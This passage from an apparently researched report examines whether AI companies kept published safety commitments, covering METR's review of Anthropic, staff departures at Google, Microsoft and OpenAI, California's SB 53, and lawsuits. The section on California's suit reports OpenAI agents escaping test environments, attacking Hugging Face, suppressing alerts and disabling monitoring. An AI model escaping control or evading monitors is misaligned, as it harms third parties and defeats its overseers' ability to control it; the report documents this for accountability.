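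METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. Anthropic's public sentence was therefore literally true, but a reader could easily have assumed the figure was 1.3 or 1.5. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. METR also thought it plausible that the company had already crossed its warning threshold by 15 July. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

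Anthropic wrote in its policy that it intended its risk reports to be "direct, candid, and informative". That promise is best labeled **reinterpreted**, because Anthropic published an accurate statement but left out the most important uncertainty. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz made a related complaint about the whole document, that Anthropic conceded several objections without changing its conclusions.

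### Twice as fast

The other review, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), covered Anthropic's research up to October and drew on internal benchmark scores, training data and staff interviews. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. AP (2026) reported the doubling, but Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's range was wide, from about 1.3 to 3 times.

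The factor of two matters because Anthropic had based its threshold on it. In the July 2026 version of its policy, Anthropic considers the threshold met if it can "observe or expect" double the normal rate of progress and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. In Anthropic's example, computing power and efficiency each normally triple in a year, so a model's effective compute grows ninefold. Doubling the rate would mean fitting two such years of growth into one, an 81-fold increase.

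This is much harder than doubling researchers' productivity. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates the difference with a simple model. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, better methods have to supply all the extra progress, so they must improve two to three times as fast. But researchers also need computing power for experiments, so speeding up their work alone has less effect. In this model, their work must speed up by the square of that factor, or about four to nine times.

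Anthropic's original wording in February could have meant either kind of doubling. In April, the company clarified that it meant the one that was harder to reach. Under the easier reading, Anthropic would probably have crossed the threshold much sooner. The clarification was still fair, because Anthropic had written about compressing two years of "AI progress" into one, which fits the harder reading better.

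Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the review or see the unredacted version. She thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

### The redactions

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. It said it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

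Anthropic's reason for the redaction is plausible. A detailed account of how it sped up its research could help competitors do the same, which would be bad for safety if faster progress is dangerous. Helping competitors would also hurt Anthropic's business, so readers can't tell how much of the redaction was for safety. Mowshowitz praised the company for allowing the investigation at all but suggested that Congress should obtain the full report.

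This was useful external review by the definition used here, because METR saw evidence that the public could not, disagreed with Anthropic, and published its disagreement. But readers have to trust METR's reasoning, since they can't check it against that evidence.

### Anthropic meets its threshold

Anthropic changed its position twice in about two weeks in the filings for its stock-market listing. On 26 October it warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it admitted that this had already happened and added that it "may imminently meet" its threshold. On 10 November, in a filing that Zinner quotes, it announced that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall pace and the models it expected to build, not on what it had seen from current models.

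The announcement came five days after METR's reviews, but it is unclear whether the reviews prompted it. Anthropic had given its warning on 2 November, before METR published anything. But Anthropic had the right to redact METR's work, so it must have seen at least some of it in advance. The 10 November decision was also based on forecasts, and METR had not been allowed to publicly describe Anthropic's forecasts for future models.

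Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, so most people would have learned of the decision only from a document written for investors. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, stated that the model had not met the threshold, though Anthropic was uncertain. The statements are compatible because the system card covers only that model, while the investor document describes where the company's research is heading.

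Under the current policy, meeting the threshold commits Anthropic to plans to work on much stronger security, keep central records of its AI development, use AI to search those records for suspicious behaviour, and test its models and safeguards more thoroughly. Its risk reports on this work also require external review. The next report is due by mid-February 2027, so these promises are still untested.

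The 2025 policy would have demanded much more. Its highest threshold for AI research used the same measure, two years of progress in one year, and a model that reached it would have needed at least enough security to prevent theft by states. Without that security, Anthropic would have had to pause or rely on its exception for competitors. A pause might still not have been due in November, because the old threshold concerned what a model could already do. But Anthropic changed the policy in February, before the commitment to pause had imposed any burden on it, and the change began to matter within nine months.

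Karnofsky's argument about incentives looks somewhat stronger after November. Anthropic declared that it had crossed a threshold before the evidence forced it to, which may have been easier because it no longer had to pause. But its cautious wording in August suggests that it still had some reason to understate progress even without the pause requirement.

### The November statement

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI, released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signatories objected that Anthropic warns against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop its promise to pause unilaterally, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before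 IPO*. The signatories ranged from safety researchers to supporters of faster development, who rarely agree about AI, and the organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

Anthropic had already answered this criticism in general terms. Amodei had called in September for the industry to slow down. Mowshowitz found that Anthropic's October filing showed it was willing to host outside evaluators on its own but treated any slowdown as a matter for the whole industry. Anthropic also told investors that it would lose to its competitors if it did not use AI to improve AI.

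A company can warn about a race and still take part in it without contradicting itself, if it believes dropping out would only help less careful rivals. This defence is strongest for a company that others would quickly overtake. It is weaker for one near the front whose research is accelerating, because its competitors are also trying to keep up with it. Anthropic's remaining promise to delay when it is ahead applies only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, so a lead of a few months would probably not be enough.

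## Staff departures and what employees report from inside

METR saw Anthropic's private evidence only because the company allowed it. Employees see that kind of evidence as part of their jobs, and some describe it after they leave. Their accounts are most useful for judging promises about internal matters, such as how much computing power safety researchers get, because outsiders can't check those against a launch date or a contract.

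### Google's dispute with Gebru and Mitchell

Google wrote in its 2018 principles that innovation was rooted in "open inquiry, intellectual rigor, integrity, and collaboration", and that it would share its knowledge of AI. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, two computer scientists, led a team at Google that studied the harms AI can do.

In 2020 they and several co-authors wrote a paper on the risks of large language models, such as their energy use and the prejudices they absorb from text on the internet. In November Google's managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or take the names of Google employees off it. She asked who had criticised the paper and why, and said that if Google did not tell her, she would agree a date to leave. In early December Google told her she was leaving immediately.

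Google described this as accepting her resignation. Gebru said the company had fired her, and Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* describes it the same way. Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research at the time, told staff that the paper ignored relevant work, including ways to make models more efficient. He also said that reviewers needed two weeks but had received the paper only a day before the deadline. Members of Gebru's team replied that Google often approved papers at a day's notice. If so, the two-week rule does little to explain Google's objection to the paper, though its managers may still have thought the paper was weak.

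Google fired Mitchell in February 2021, saying she had moved confidential documents and other employees' private data out of the company. According to press reports, she had been searching her messages for evidence that Google had mistreated Gebru, which is compatible with Google's account.

Google had never promised that its researchers could publish without approval, and "open inquiry" is too vague to compare with a decision about one paper, so this report does not judge whether Google kept its principle in this case. The case still harmed the company. Platformer reports that several more leaders left the department and that Google lost credibility on responsible AI.

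### Microsoft's ethics and society team

Microsoft had two groups that dealt with its AI principles. The Office of Responsible AI wrote the rules, and the ethics and society team helped designers and engineers apply them. A former employee told Platformer that product staff would read the principles and not know how they applied to their work. The ethics and society team invented a role-playing game in which designers imagined the harm a product might do.

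Microsoft's ethics and society team had about 30 members in 2020. In October 2022 Microsoft cut it to about seven and moved most of the others elsewhere in the company. In a recording that Platformer obtained, John Montgomery, a corporate vice president, told the team that pressure from Microsoft's top executives to get OpenAI's models to customers quickly was "very very high". One employee asked him to reconsider. He refused, but said the team was "evolving", not going away. On 6 March 2023 the remaining members learned on a call that Microsoft was eliminating it.

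In 2022, in one of its last projects, the team warned that Bing Image Creator, which makes pictures from text, could copy a living artist's style so closely that people could hardly tell the results from the originals. The team suggested blocking living artists' names and setting up a marketplace for their work. Employees said Microsoft did neither before it launched the tool in several test countries. Microsoft said it had modified the tool to address the team's concerns. These statements don't necessarily conflict, because Microsoft could have made other changes.

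Meyer (2023) reported in *Microsoft’s A.I. ethics layoffs send a worrying signal* that Microsoft defended the layoffs by saying its product teams now had their own people accountable for applying the principles. The company also said that its total investment in this work was growing, and the Office of Responsible AI stayed open. Placing specialists in product teams is reasonable because they hear about plans earlier, but they may also find it harder to object to a launch that the whole team is working towards.

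This case also gets no outcome because Microsoft had made no known public promise to keep the team and Montgomery gave his assurance in a private meeting.

### OpenAI's promise of 20% of its computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a new team to work on superalignment, which means getting AI systems much smarter than people to follow human intentions. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, would lead the team. In *Introducing Superalignment*, OpenAI promised to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the problem over the next four years. Leike wrote at the time that this was "not a small amount", as quoted in AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

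OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after Sutskever and Leike resigned, and reassigned its roughly 25 members. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) draws on interviews with six people familiar with the team's work, all of whom said the team never got close to 20%. It received a much smaller share through OpenAI's ordinary budget, which the company reassessed every quarter. Managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budgets. Five of the six said the shortage got worse after the board's failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023, while one said it had existed from the beginning. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

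It is harder than it looks to say how much OpenAI owed. One source told Kahn that nobody had ever explained to the team how to calculate the 20%, and gave three possible readings. If OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power a year by July 2023, they would work out like this:

| Reading | Each of the first three years | Fourth year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 20 units | 20 units | 80 units |
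| 5% every year | 5 units | 5 units | 20 units |
| Most of it at the end | 1 or 2 units | 14 to 17 units | 20 units |

The sources' evidence rules out the first reading, but a team that got 5% would also have been far below 20%. The wording helps OpenAI in two other ways. "To date" fixed the amount at the July 2023 level, so the promised amount would become a smaller share of the company's computing power as it bought more chips. OpenAI also promised the computing power to the problem, not to this team, and wrote that it expected "many teams to contribute".

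In the summer of 2024, Altman restated the promise in a post on X, writing that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to "safety efforts across the entire company". The 20% may be a share of a larger total, but its purpose is much broader. Work to stop today's chatbot from giving dangerous advice would count, even if it contributed nothing to controlling a future superintelligence.

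The outcome is **reinterpreted**. The four years do not end until July 2027, and OpenAI has published no figures that would show whether it breached the promise, though many people would say it did and may turn out to be right. If OpenAI was serious about the promise, it could at least have told the team which of the three readings it was using.

Later in 2024, OpenAI closed another safety team, AGI Readiness, which studied the risks of AGI, including the concentration of power in a few companies. Rosie Campbell, who worked on the team, testified about this in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, according to Piedmont Exedra, a local news site. OpenAI offered the team's members the chance to find other jobs in the company, but Campbell saw none that would let her continue the work she wanted to do. She thought it would be hard for OpenAI to achieve its mission without that work.

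Musk's lawyers had called Campbell as a witness, and she seems to have dated the end of the superalignment team to late 2024, about six months after it actually ended. Neither is a strong reason to doubt her account of her own team. OpenAI had made no known promise to keep her team open.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

The people who spoke to Kahn wanted to remain anonymous partly because they could have lost their shares. OpenAI had required departing employees to sign an agreement that banned them from criticising the company or mentioning the ban. If they broke the agreement, OpenAI could take back shares they had already earned. Employees also heard that they would lose those shares if they refused to sign.

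The news site Vox revealed these terms in May 2024. Altman replied that he had not known about the provision and was "genuinely embarrassed". He said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares and was already correcting its paperwork. Vox then published company documents that contained similar provisions and Altman's signature. He may have signed them without reading them closely, but that would be a poor excuse for a chief executive.

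OpenAI promised to correct the agreements and soon released most former employees from the ban on criticism. This doesn't show whether OpenAI would keep such a promise against its own interests, because after Vox's reports, keeping the terms would probably have harmed the company more than dropping them.

The agreements could keep former staff quiet even if OpenAI never enforced them. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who quit in April 2024, refused to sign and expected to lose his shares. Most people would be reluctant to take that risk to give a newspaper interview. So until May 2024, the lack of public complaints from former OpenAI staff was very weak evidence that they had no complaints.

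### Interviews with ethics staff and product managers

These cases come from three companies and a few people. Four interview studies cover many more companies, though most omit company names to protect the people interviewed.

For *Owning Ethics* (2019), Metcalf, Moss and boyd interviewed 17 people at large technology companies and attended meetings of staff responsible for ethics. At nearly every meeting, someone brought up how hard it was to get any measure of ethics into employees' annual reviews, which rewarded revenue, launches and clicks. One interviewee said that ethics never makes a company money but can save it a lot.

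Metcalf and colleagues also described three beliefs that shaped the ethics work. Many people in the industry thought that talented engineers were the best judges of ethical problems, that technology could solve those problems, and that a company could pursue ethics only as far as the market allowed. Companies therefore favoured checklists and software tools, which fitted the way engineers already worked. The danger was that staff would complete a checklist and assume they had dealt with the ethics.

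Four years later, Ali and colleagues reported similar problems from 25 interviews, mostly with current or former ethics workers. One, whom they call Kate, rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with product teams and instead offered to help them make a better product. An intern had three bosses in three months and couldn't find out which projects the company had already tried. Another, Dave, left his company because he expected that if he found a problem just before a launch, he would have to act as a whistleblower without any protection.

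Interviewees said that people from marginalised groups often felt most obliged to speak up and had more to lose by doing so, and many gave Gebru's departure from Google as an example. Ali and colleagues also asked ten product managers whether their companies had a responsible AI team. Six replied, and only one had heard of such a team.

Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024), in *Minimum Viable Ethics*, interviewed 26 people who worked on AI ethics at eight companies between February and July 2023. By then some companies required an ethics review before release. Product teams there had to submit documents about possible harms, and reviewers could insist on some changes before launch. Because the teams knew the review was coming, they had to think about it earlier.

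Formal reviews did not always give ethics staff much power. At a company with well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures, one applied scientist joined the review of an important product three months before launch and was told, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think."

Ethics staff told Ahlawat and colleagues that they got results mainly when they could point to a law, a problem with product quality or a public scandal, and that legal risk worked best. One manager said that if a fairness problem carried no legal risk in the near future and fixing it would seriously hurt the product, there was "virtually no way to get that work on the road today". Some interviewees accepted having so little authority. They thought product managers should make the final decision, because a product also has to be useful and affordable.

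### What product managers say

Ethics workers tend to describe product managers as having the power to decide. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, which first appeared in 2025, is based on interviews with 25 product managers in the United States and a survey of 303 people in product-related jobs in several countries, about half of whom called themselves product managers.

The managers mostly saw themselves as following standards set by their superiors. About 77% of those surveyed said it was unclear what responsible use of generative AI meant. Some assumed that another team had already checked the tools they were using. One interviewee described the pressure to ship: "I want to get promoted, but I can't because I can't ship this thing."

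About 80% of respondents had done something to use AI responsibly, but easier steps were more common. Some 47% had considered privacy and acted to protect it, while only 14% had tested a system by attacking it. People whose companies had a policy on generative AI were much more likely to report such testing. The researchers give an odds ratio of 14.44 and describe a policy as making the practice up to fourteen times more likely.

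That description is too strong, because odds are not the same as probability. Suppose 5% of people at companies without a policy test their systems this way. Their odds are 5 to 95, and multiplying those odds by 14.44 gives a probability of about 43%, less than nine times the original 5%. This would still be a very large difference, but the policy may not be the cause. A company that cares about safety is likely to both write a policy and pay for testing.

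There are other reasons to treat the survey with caution. The same people reported both their company's policies and their own behaviour, and nobody checked either. Google paid for the research, and a large Californian technology company circulated the invitation to the interviews, although the researchers assured participants that that company would not see their answers.

### How a principle loses its force

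Together, the interviews explain how a company can publish a principle in good faith and then fail to follow it. The company hires people to apply the principle, but they have no products of their own and no authority to delay anyone else's, so they can change a product only by persuading its manager.

A manager has a launch date and a list of goals, and the goals usually don't include the company's principles. If an ethics worker asks for a new dataset or another month of tests, the manager has to give up something that counts towards promotion to avoid a harm that may never happen. Many managers are sympathetic and still say no. Ethics workers do better with managers who already care about the issue, so how well a company follows its principles can vary between teams.

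When a company reorganises, ethics workers can lose contacts that took months to build, or the company may decide it no longer needs an ethics team. The company can do this without repealing its published principle, which stays on its website.

OpenAI's superalignment team had advantages that most ethics teams lack, including a public promise and a co-founder in charge, but it had a similar problem. The quarterly budget didn't clearly provide for the promise, so the team had to keep asking for chips. Sutskever was the only person on the team with enough influence to get them, according to Kahn's sources, and he never returned to work after the crisis of November 2023.

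The obvious remedy is to build the principle into a process that product teams can't skip, as many companies do with privacy and security. The interviews in *Minimum Viable Ethics* suggest that this helps, since people at companies with required reviews had more bargaining power. But a required review can become a formality, as Metcalf and colleagues feared checklists would. Reviewers also need the authority to delay a launch, which companies seem most reluctant to give them.

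### How far to trust these accounts

People who leave a company over its principles are unrepresentative of its staff, since they probably disagreed with its decisions more than most of their colleagues did. People also generally think their own team deserved more money. Every research team at OpenAI wanted more chips, but the superalignment team's complaints are stronger evidence because OpenAI had promised it a specific share.

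Leike and John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who left in August 2024, both joined Anthropic, which benefits when OpenAI looks careless. But Leike criticized OpenAI before he announced the move, and other people confirmed what he said about computing power, so his new job is not a good reason to dismiss his criticisms.

Employee accounts can be biased in both directions. Confidentiality agreements discourage critics from talking, and current employees risk their careers if they speak out. But satisfied employees have little reason to call a journalist, and an ethics team that quietly prevented a bad launch would probably not appear in this evidence.

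The most reliable accounts include something an outsider can check. Platformer had a recording of Montgomery's meeting, and Vox had OpenAI's documents. Kahn's six sources were anonymous, but they agreed on the main point and disagreed on a detail, which makes it less likely that they coordinated their story. Interview studies are good evidence of how ethics work feels and where it gets stuck, but not of how often companies break their principles, because none of the researchers compared a particular promise with what the company did.

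### Whether departures were a warning

Departures usually came after the decision that caused them. OpenAI had been refusing the superalignment team's requests for months before Leike resigned. The DeepMind researchers who left in 2026 did so after Google signed its classified agreement. Employees at either company would have learned little from the resignations about decisions their leaders had already made.

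The departures were often outsiders' first sign of a problem. Leike's posts appeared within days of GPT-4o's launch, before the press reported on that model's hurried safety tests. Fortune (2024) named eight more researchers who had left by August 2024, including Schulman. In April 2025, OpenAI loosened its safety framework.

Microsoft also shrank its ethics and society team before some of the trouble. It made the cuts in October 2022, when the team was studying the risks of using OpenAI's technology, and launched the Bing chatbot four months later. A larger team might not have changed the launch, since Microsoft ignored even OpenAI's warning.

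Departures have a mixed record as forecasts, though. In 2026 OpenAI slowed GPT-6 Astra because of its framework and cancelled the release of the model's successor. Anyone judging the company by the resignations of 2024 would probably have expected it to ignore the framework once a rule got in the way of an important model. The reply to Leike from Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, makes the outcome less surprising. It promised "rigorous testing" and put more emphasis on the models OpenAI was developing at the time than on theories about controlling future ones. The researchers who left were right that OpenAI was giving up on their kind of safety work, but it did not give up on all safety work.

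## Courts, regulators and laws that enforce a company's own words

Governments can sometimes make a company keep its promises, while employees who leave over a broken one can rarely do more than describe it. The rulings in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon were about how far officials may punish a company for insisting on its own limits. Other cases involve companies accused of ignoring their own limits.

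A published principle is usually not a contract. The company hasn't agreed it with anyone in particular, so a member of the public who relied on it has no obvious right to sue. It can still become binding in four main ways:

| Route | Why the company's words count | Who can enforce them | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer-protection law | They misled customers or the public | Mainly state attorneys general and the Federal Trade Commission | California's 2026 suit against OpenAI |
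| Charity law | A charity must use its assets for its stated purpose | Mainly attorneys general | The review of OpenAI's restructuring |
| An agreement with a regulator | The company accepted conditions in return for approval | The regulator that signed | OpenAI's 2025 agreement with California |
| A law on safety frameworks | The law orders the company to follow what it published | The state's attorney general | California's SB 53 |

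### Safety claims as advertising

California's Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. A statement can count as fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public, even if nobody at the company meant to lie. The attorney general can ask a court to stop the practice and impose "mandatory civil penalties for each act", according to *People v. Hyundai*, a complaint by the California Attorney General's Office in an unrelated case. The maximum penalty is $2,500 per violation, but a court may count thousands of violations if a claim reached thousands of people.

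A company can lose a case over a published claim only if the claim is specific enough to mislead someone. Courts treat vague boasts as sales talk that no reasonable customer relies on, so OpenAI is unlikely to lose a case over its hope that everyone will have "an excellent life". Claiming that it tests every model in a sealed environment would be riskier.

Several states have used similar laws against OpenAI. In June 2026 Florida alleged that the company had ignored expert warnings and falsely assured users that ChatGPT was safe (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier files first nation state led lawsuit against OpenAI*). Eight more states sued separately on 14 October but used the same lawyers, and Bernard and Hendrix found large identical passages in the complaints (*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). Texas has also sued (Law360, *Texas Sues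 OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*).

According to Zweifel-Keegan in *A view from DC*, the eight states mainly allege that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while speeding up its safety testing. This allegation resembles the complaints about GPT-4o's single week of tests. But most of the harms the states describe involve children or dangerous advice, so the suits are more about what OpenAI told its customers than about its framework for catastrophic risks.

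Florida also wants a court to stop OpenAI from developing models without third-party guardrails, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. OpenAI never promised to use such guardrails, so the order would impose a new rule on the company rather than enforce a promise it had made.

### SB 53, step by step

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, usually called SB 53, deals with safety frameworks directly. It took effect in January 2026. Its strictest duties fall on developers that train models with very large amounts of computing power and have annual revenue above $500 million:

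1. The developer publishes a framework explaining how it identifies dangerous capabilities, chooses safeguards, protects its model weights and responds to incidents.
2. It follows that framework.
3. It makes no materially false or misleading statement about whether it is following it. The law makes an exception for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.
4. It reports critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, it has to alert the authorities within 24 hours.
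5. If it fails at any of these steps, the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on how serious the violation is.

The framework has to cover catastrophic risks, which the law defines as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

When xAI broke its own limit on dishonesty in August 2025, the worst it faced under its framework was bad publicity. If it had done the same in January 2026, California could have sought a penalty under state law, provided xAI was large enough for the law to cover and the limit was part of the framework it had published under that law.

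SB 53 also settles part of the argument about late safety reports. A developer must publish a report on a new or substantially modified model no later than the day it deploys the model. "Deploy" generally means making the model available to outsiders, except when the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. Google would have trouble arguing that this exception covers its "experimental" release of Gemini 2.5 Pro to all its free users.

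### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public allegation under the law came within six weeks. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Sam Altman said it was the first to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework, meaning the model might enable significant harm, especially if automated or used at scale.

*OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that under the framework, high cybersecurity risk triggers special safeguards against misalignment, meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI had declared the risk high and then released the model without these safeguards. If so, OpenAI had failed to follow its own framework, and since January that had been illegal.

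OpenAI replied that the safeguards were needed only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It gave this explanation in the safety report it released with the model. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the report was meant to clarify it.

OpenAI's defence works only if it is right about both what the framework says and what the model can do. Its reading of the framework makes some sense, because a model that can't work alone for long has fewer opportunities to cause trouble that nobody asked for. But OpenAI wrote the framework and had ten months to fix the wording. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the campaign group Encode, read the relevant documents and wrote that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me".

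OpenAI said that proxy tests and the judgement of its experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, showed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy. It also admitted that it had no definitive way to measure this. The Midas Project pointed out that OpenAI's previous, less advanced model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. That gives some reason to doubt OpenAI's conclusion, though it doesn't prove that GPT-5.3-Codex had the level of autonomy OpenAI's framework was concerned with.

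The law's good-faith exception could protect OpenAI's statement that it was "confident in our compliance", but it doesn't cover the separate duty to follow the framework. A judge would still have to decide what the framework required. Courts often read an unclear contract against whoever drafted it, though it is uncertain whether they would treat a company's safety framework the same way.

California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no finding or penalty has become public. This report classifies the outcome as **reinterpreted**. OpenAI could have avoided the dispute by revising the framework before the launch, which SB 53 allows.

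### A low floor

Tyler Johnston, who founded The Midas Project, called the possible violation "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is". He complained that companies choose their own safety plan and can change it as needed, as long as they don't violate it or lie about it.

Nobody routinely checks whether AI companies follow their published safety frameworks. California's SB 53 protects whistleblowers and requires large developers to send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally, but the developers write those summaries themselves. In 2024, California legislators passed a stricter bill that required yearly outside audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The Midas Project found the problem with GPT-5.3-Codex by comparing documents that OpenAI had published. A violation visible only in a company's internal records would be much harder to catch.

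A company can also weaken its framework without anyone's approval, as long as it publishes any material change and its reasons within 30 days. xAI made an ordinary revision of this kind in June 2026, when it removed its numerical limit on dishonesty. If it had kept the limit and exceeded it again, it would have risked a penalty.

This gives companies a reason to write vaguer promises. They can also keep separate documents for the law and for the public, as OpenAI and Anthropic already do. The reasons can be innocent, since regulators in California and Europe want particular information in a particular form. But the law might then not cover a company's best-known promises.

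Letting companies set their own thresholds, as SB 53 does, has some advantages. Legislators would struggle to write a good threshold for autonomy when OpenAI can't measure it properly, and a threshold fixed by law could be out of date within a year. SB 53 also requires companies to explain their changes. In the post that announced its new principles, Google did not explain why it had deleted its weapons ban.

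### California sues OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued the OpenAI Foundation and its commercial company. The suit followed the July attack on Hugging Face, which involved hundreds of OpenAI's agents and lasted about two and a half days. OpenAI has said it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face contacted it days later.

Bonta had opened an investigation by early September and served a subpoena at the end of that month, as announced in the California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). In the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he alleges that OpenAI misled its customers and the public with assurances that:

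- it had appropriate safeguards throughout the development of its products;
- it monitored its models robustly;
- it tested them in environments secure enough to prevent a model from breaking out and doing damage;
- it ran its experimental sessions under strict control and constant oversight.

Bonta alleges that, despite these assurances, OpenAI deliberately left out or removed safeguards while training and experimenting with models, and ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had already escaped. He also alleges that the company "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and continued testing despite evidence that its cybersecurity safeguards could not contain the models. According to the complaint, OpenAI has admitted to his office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

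The meaning of "constant oversight" may become important. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that METR testified to Congress that many of the leading companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on written instructions to the models. OpenAI could argue that automated monitoring is oversight, but a customer who read the phrase would probably expect the company to notice a two-day attack before the victim did.

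The complaint's title page cites the Unfair Competition Law and the state's public nuisance law, which covers harms that affect a large part of the community. The nuisance claim doesn't depend on what OpenAI promised, because Bonta can argue that the tests endangered the public regardless of what the company had said about them.

SB 53 is not one of the two laws, but it could still play a part, because breaking another law can count as an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law. SB 53 fits this case poorly in some ways. A loss of control counts as a critical incident if it causes death or injury, but nobody is known to have been hurt. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring can also count, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. SB 53's penalties are also limited to money, while Bonta wants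 a court to change how OpenAI works. He is also seeking the company's profits from the practices, according to Newsday's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026).

OpenAI responded that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that since the incident the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for spotting agents that act against its instructions. He said it would keep working with Bonta's office.

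The first part of this reply is a reasonable objection to calling OpenAI uniquely reckless, but it doesn't address the claim about misleading statements. If every lab has trouble controlling its agents, OpenAI had reason to describe its own controls more modestly. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) quotes Bonta comparing AI with cars and toys, which companies also may not test in ways that can hurt people.

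Bonta uses some of OpenAI's own disclosures against it. Newsday reported that he cites the company's October disclosure that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and a later research report finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. Other companies may decide to publish less as a result. But Bonta also says that OpenAI answered his subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages, and refused to describe every incident it knew of. Companies gain less from publishing less if they have to give regulators full information anyway.

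The case is undecided, and OpenAI has not yet had the chance to contest the allegations in court. If Bonta proves that OpenAI promised constant oversight of its tests and did not provide it, then OpenAI broke its promise.

A few days earlier, four nonprofits had sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, whose AI business includes Grok, under the same consumer law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes the companies' own warnings as evidence that their products are dangerous, including Dario Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". It also quotes Anthropic telling investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

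Private plaintiffs have a harder task than California Attorney General Rob Bonta, because state law requires them to show that they lost money or property themselves. It would also be strange if the most candid companies were the easiest to sue. But a company that has warned of a disaster would struggle to argue in court that nobody could have foreseen it.

### Musk's lawsuit and the attorneys general

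Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a competitor, sued the company, seeking $150 billion. He argued that it had been founded as an open, nonprofit research organisation for the benefit of humanity and had abandoned this purpose for commercial gain, particularly through its partnership with Microsoft. OpenAI replied that a traditional nonprofit could not have raised enough money to build advanced AI, and that Musk had once supported commercial structures himself.

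In May 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, a nine-member jury in Oakland found that Elon Musk had sued OpenAI too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers then dismissed the case (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). Because of that finding, the jury didn't need to decide whether OpenAI had kept its founding promise, so the verdict is not evidence that it did.

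Time limits on lawsuits make promises about an organisation's mission especially hard to enforce, because a company can move away from its mission over many years, and someone who waits until the change is undeniable may miss the deadline. Musk also named California's attorney general, Bonta, in his suit against OpenAI. MLex's *California AG Bonta asks to be dismissed from Musk-OpenAI US lawsuit* (2025) reports that Bonta asked to be removed in early 2025, partly because the US Constitution limits suits against states in federal court.

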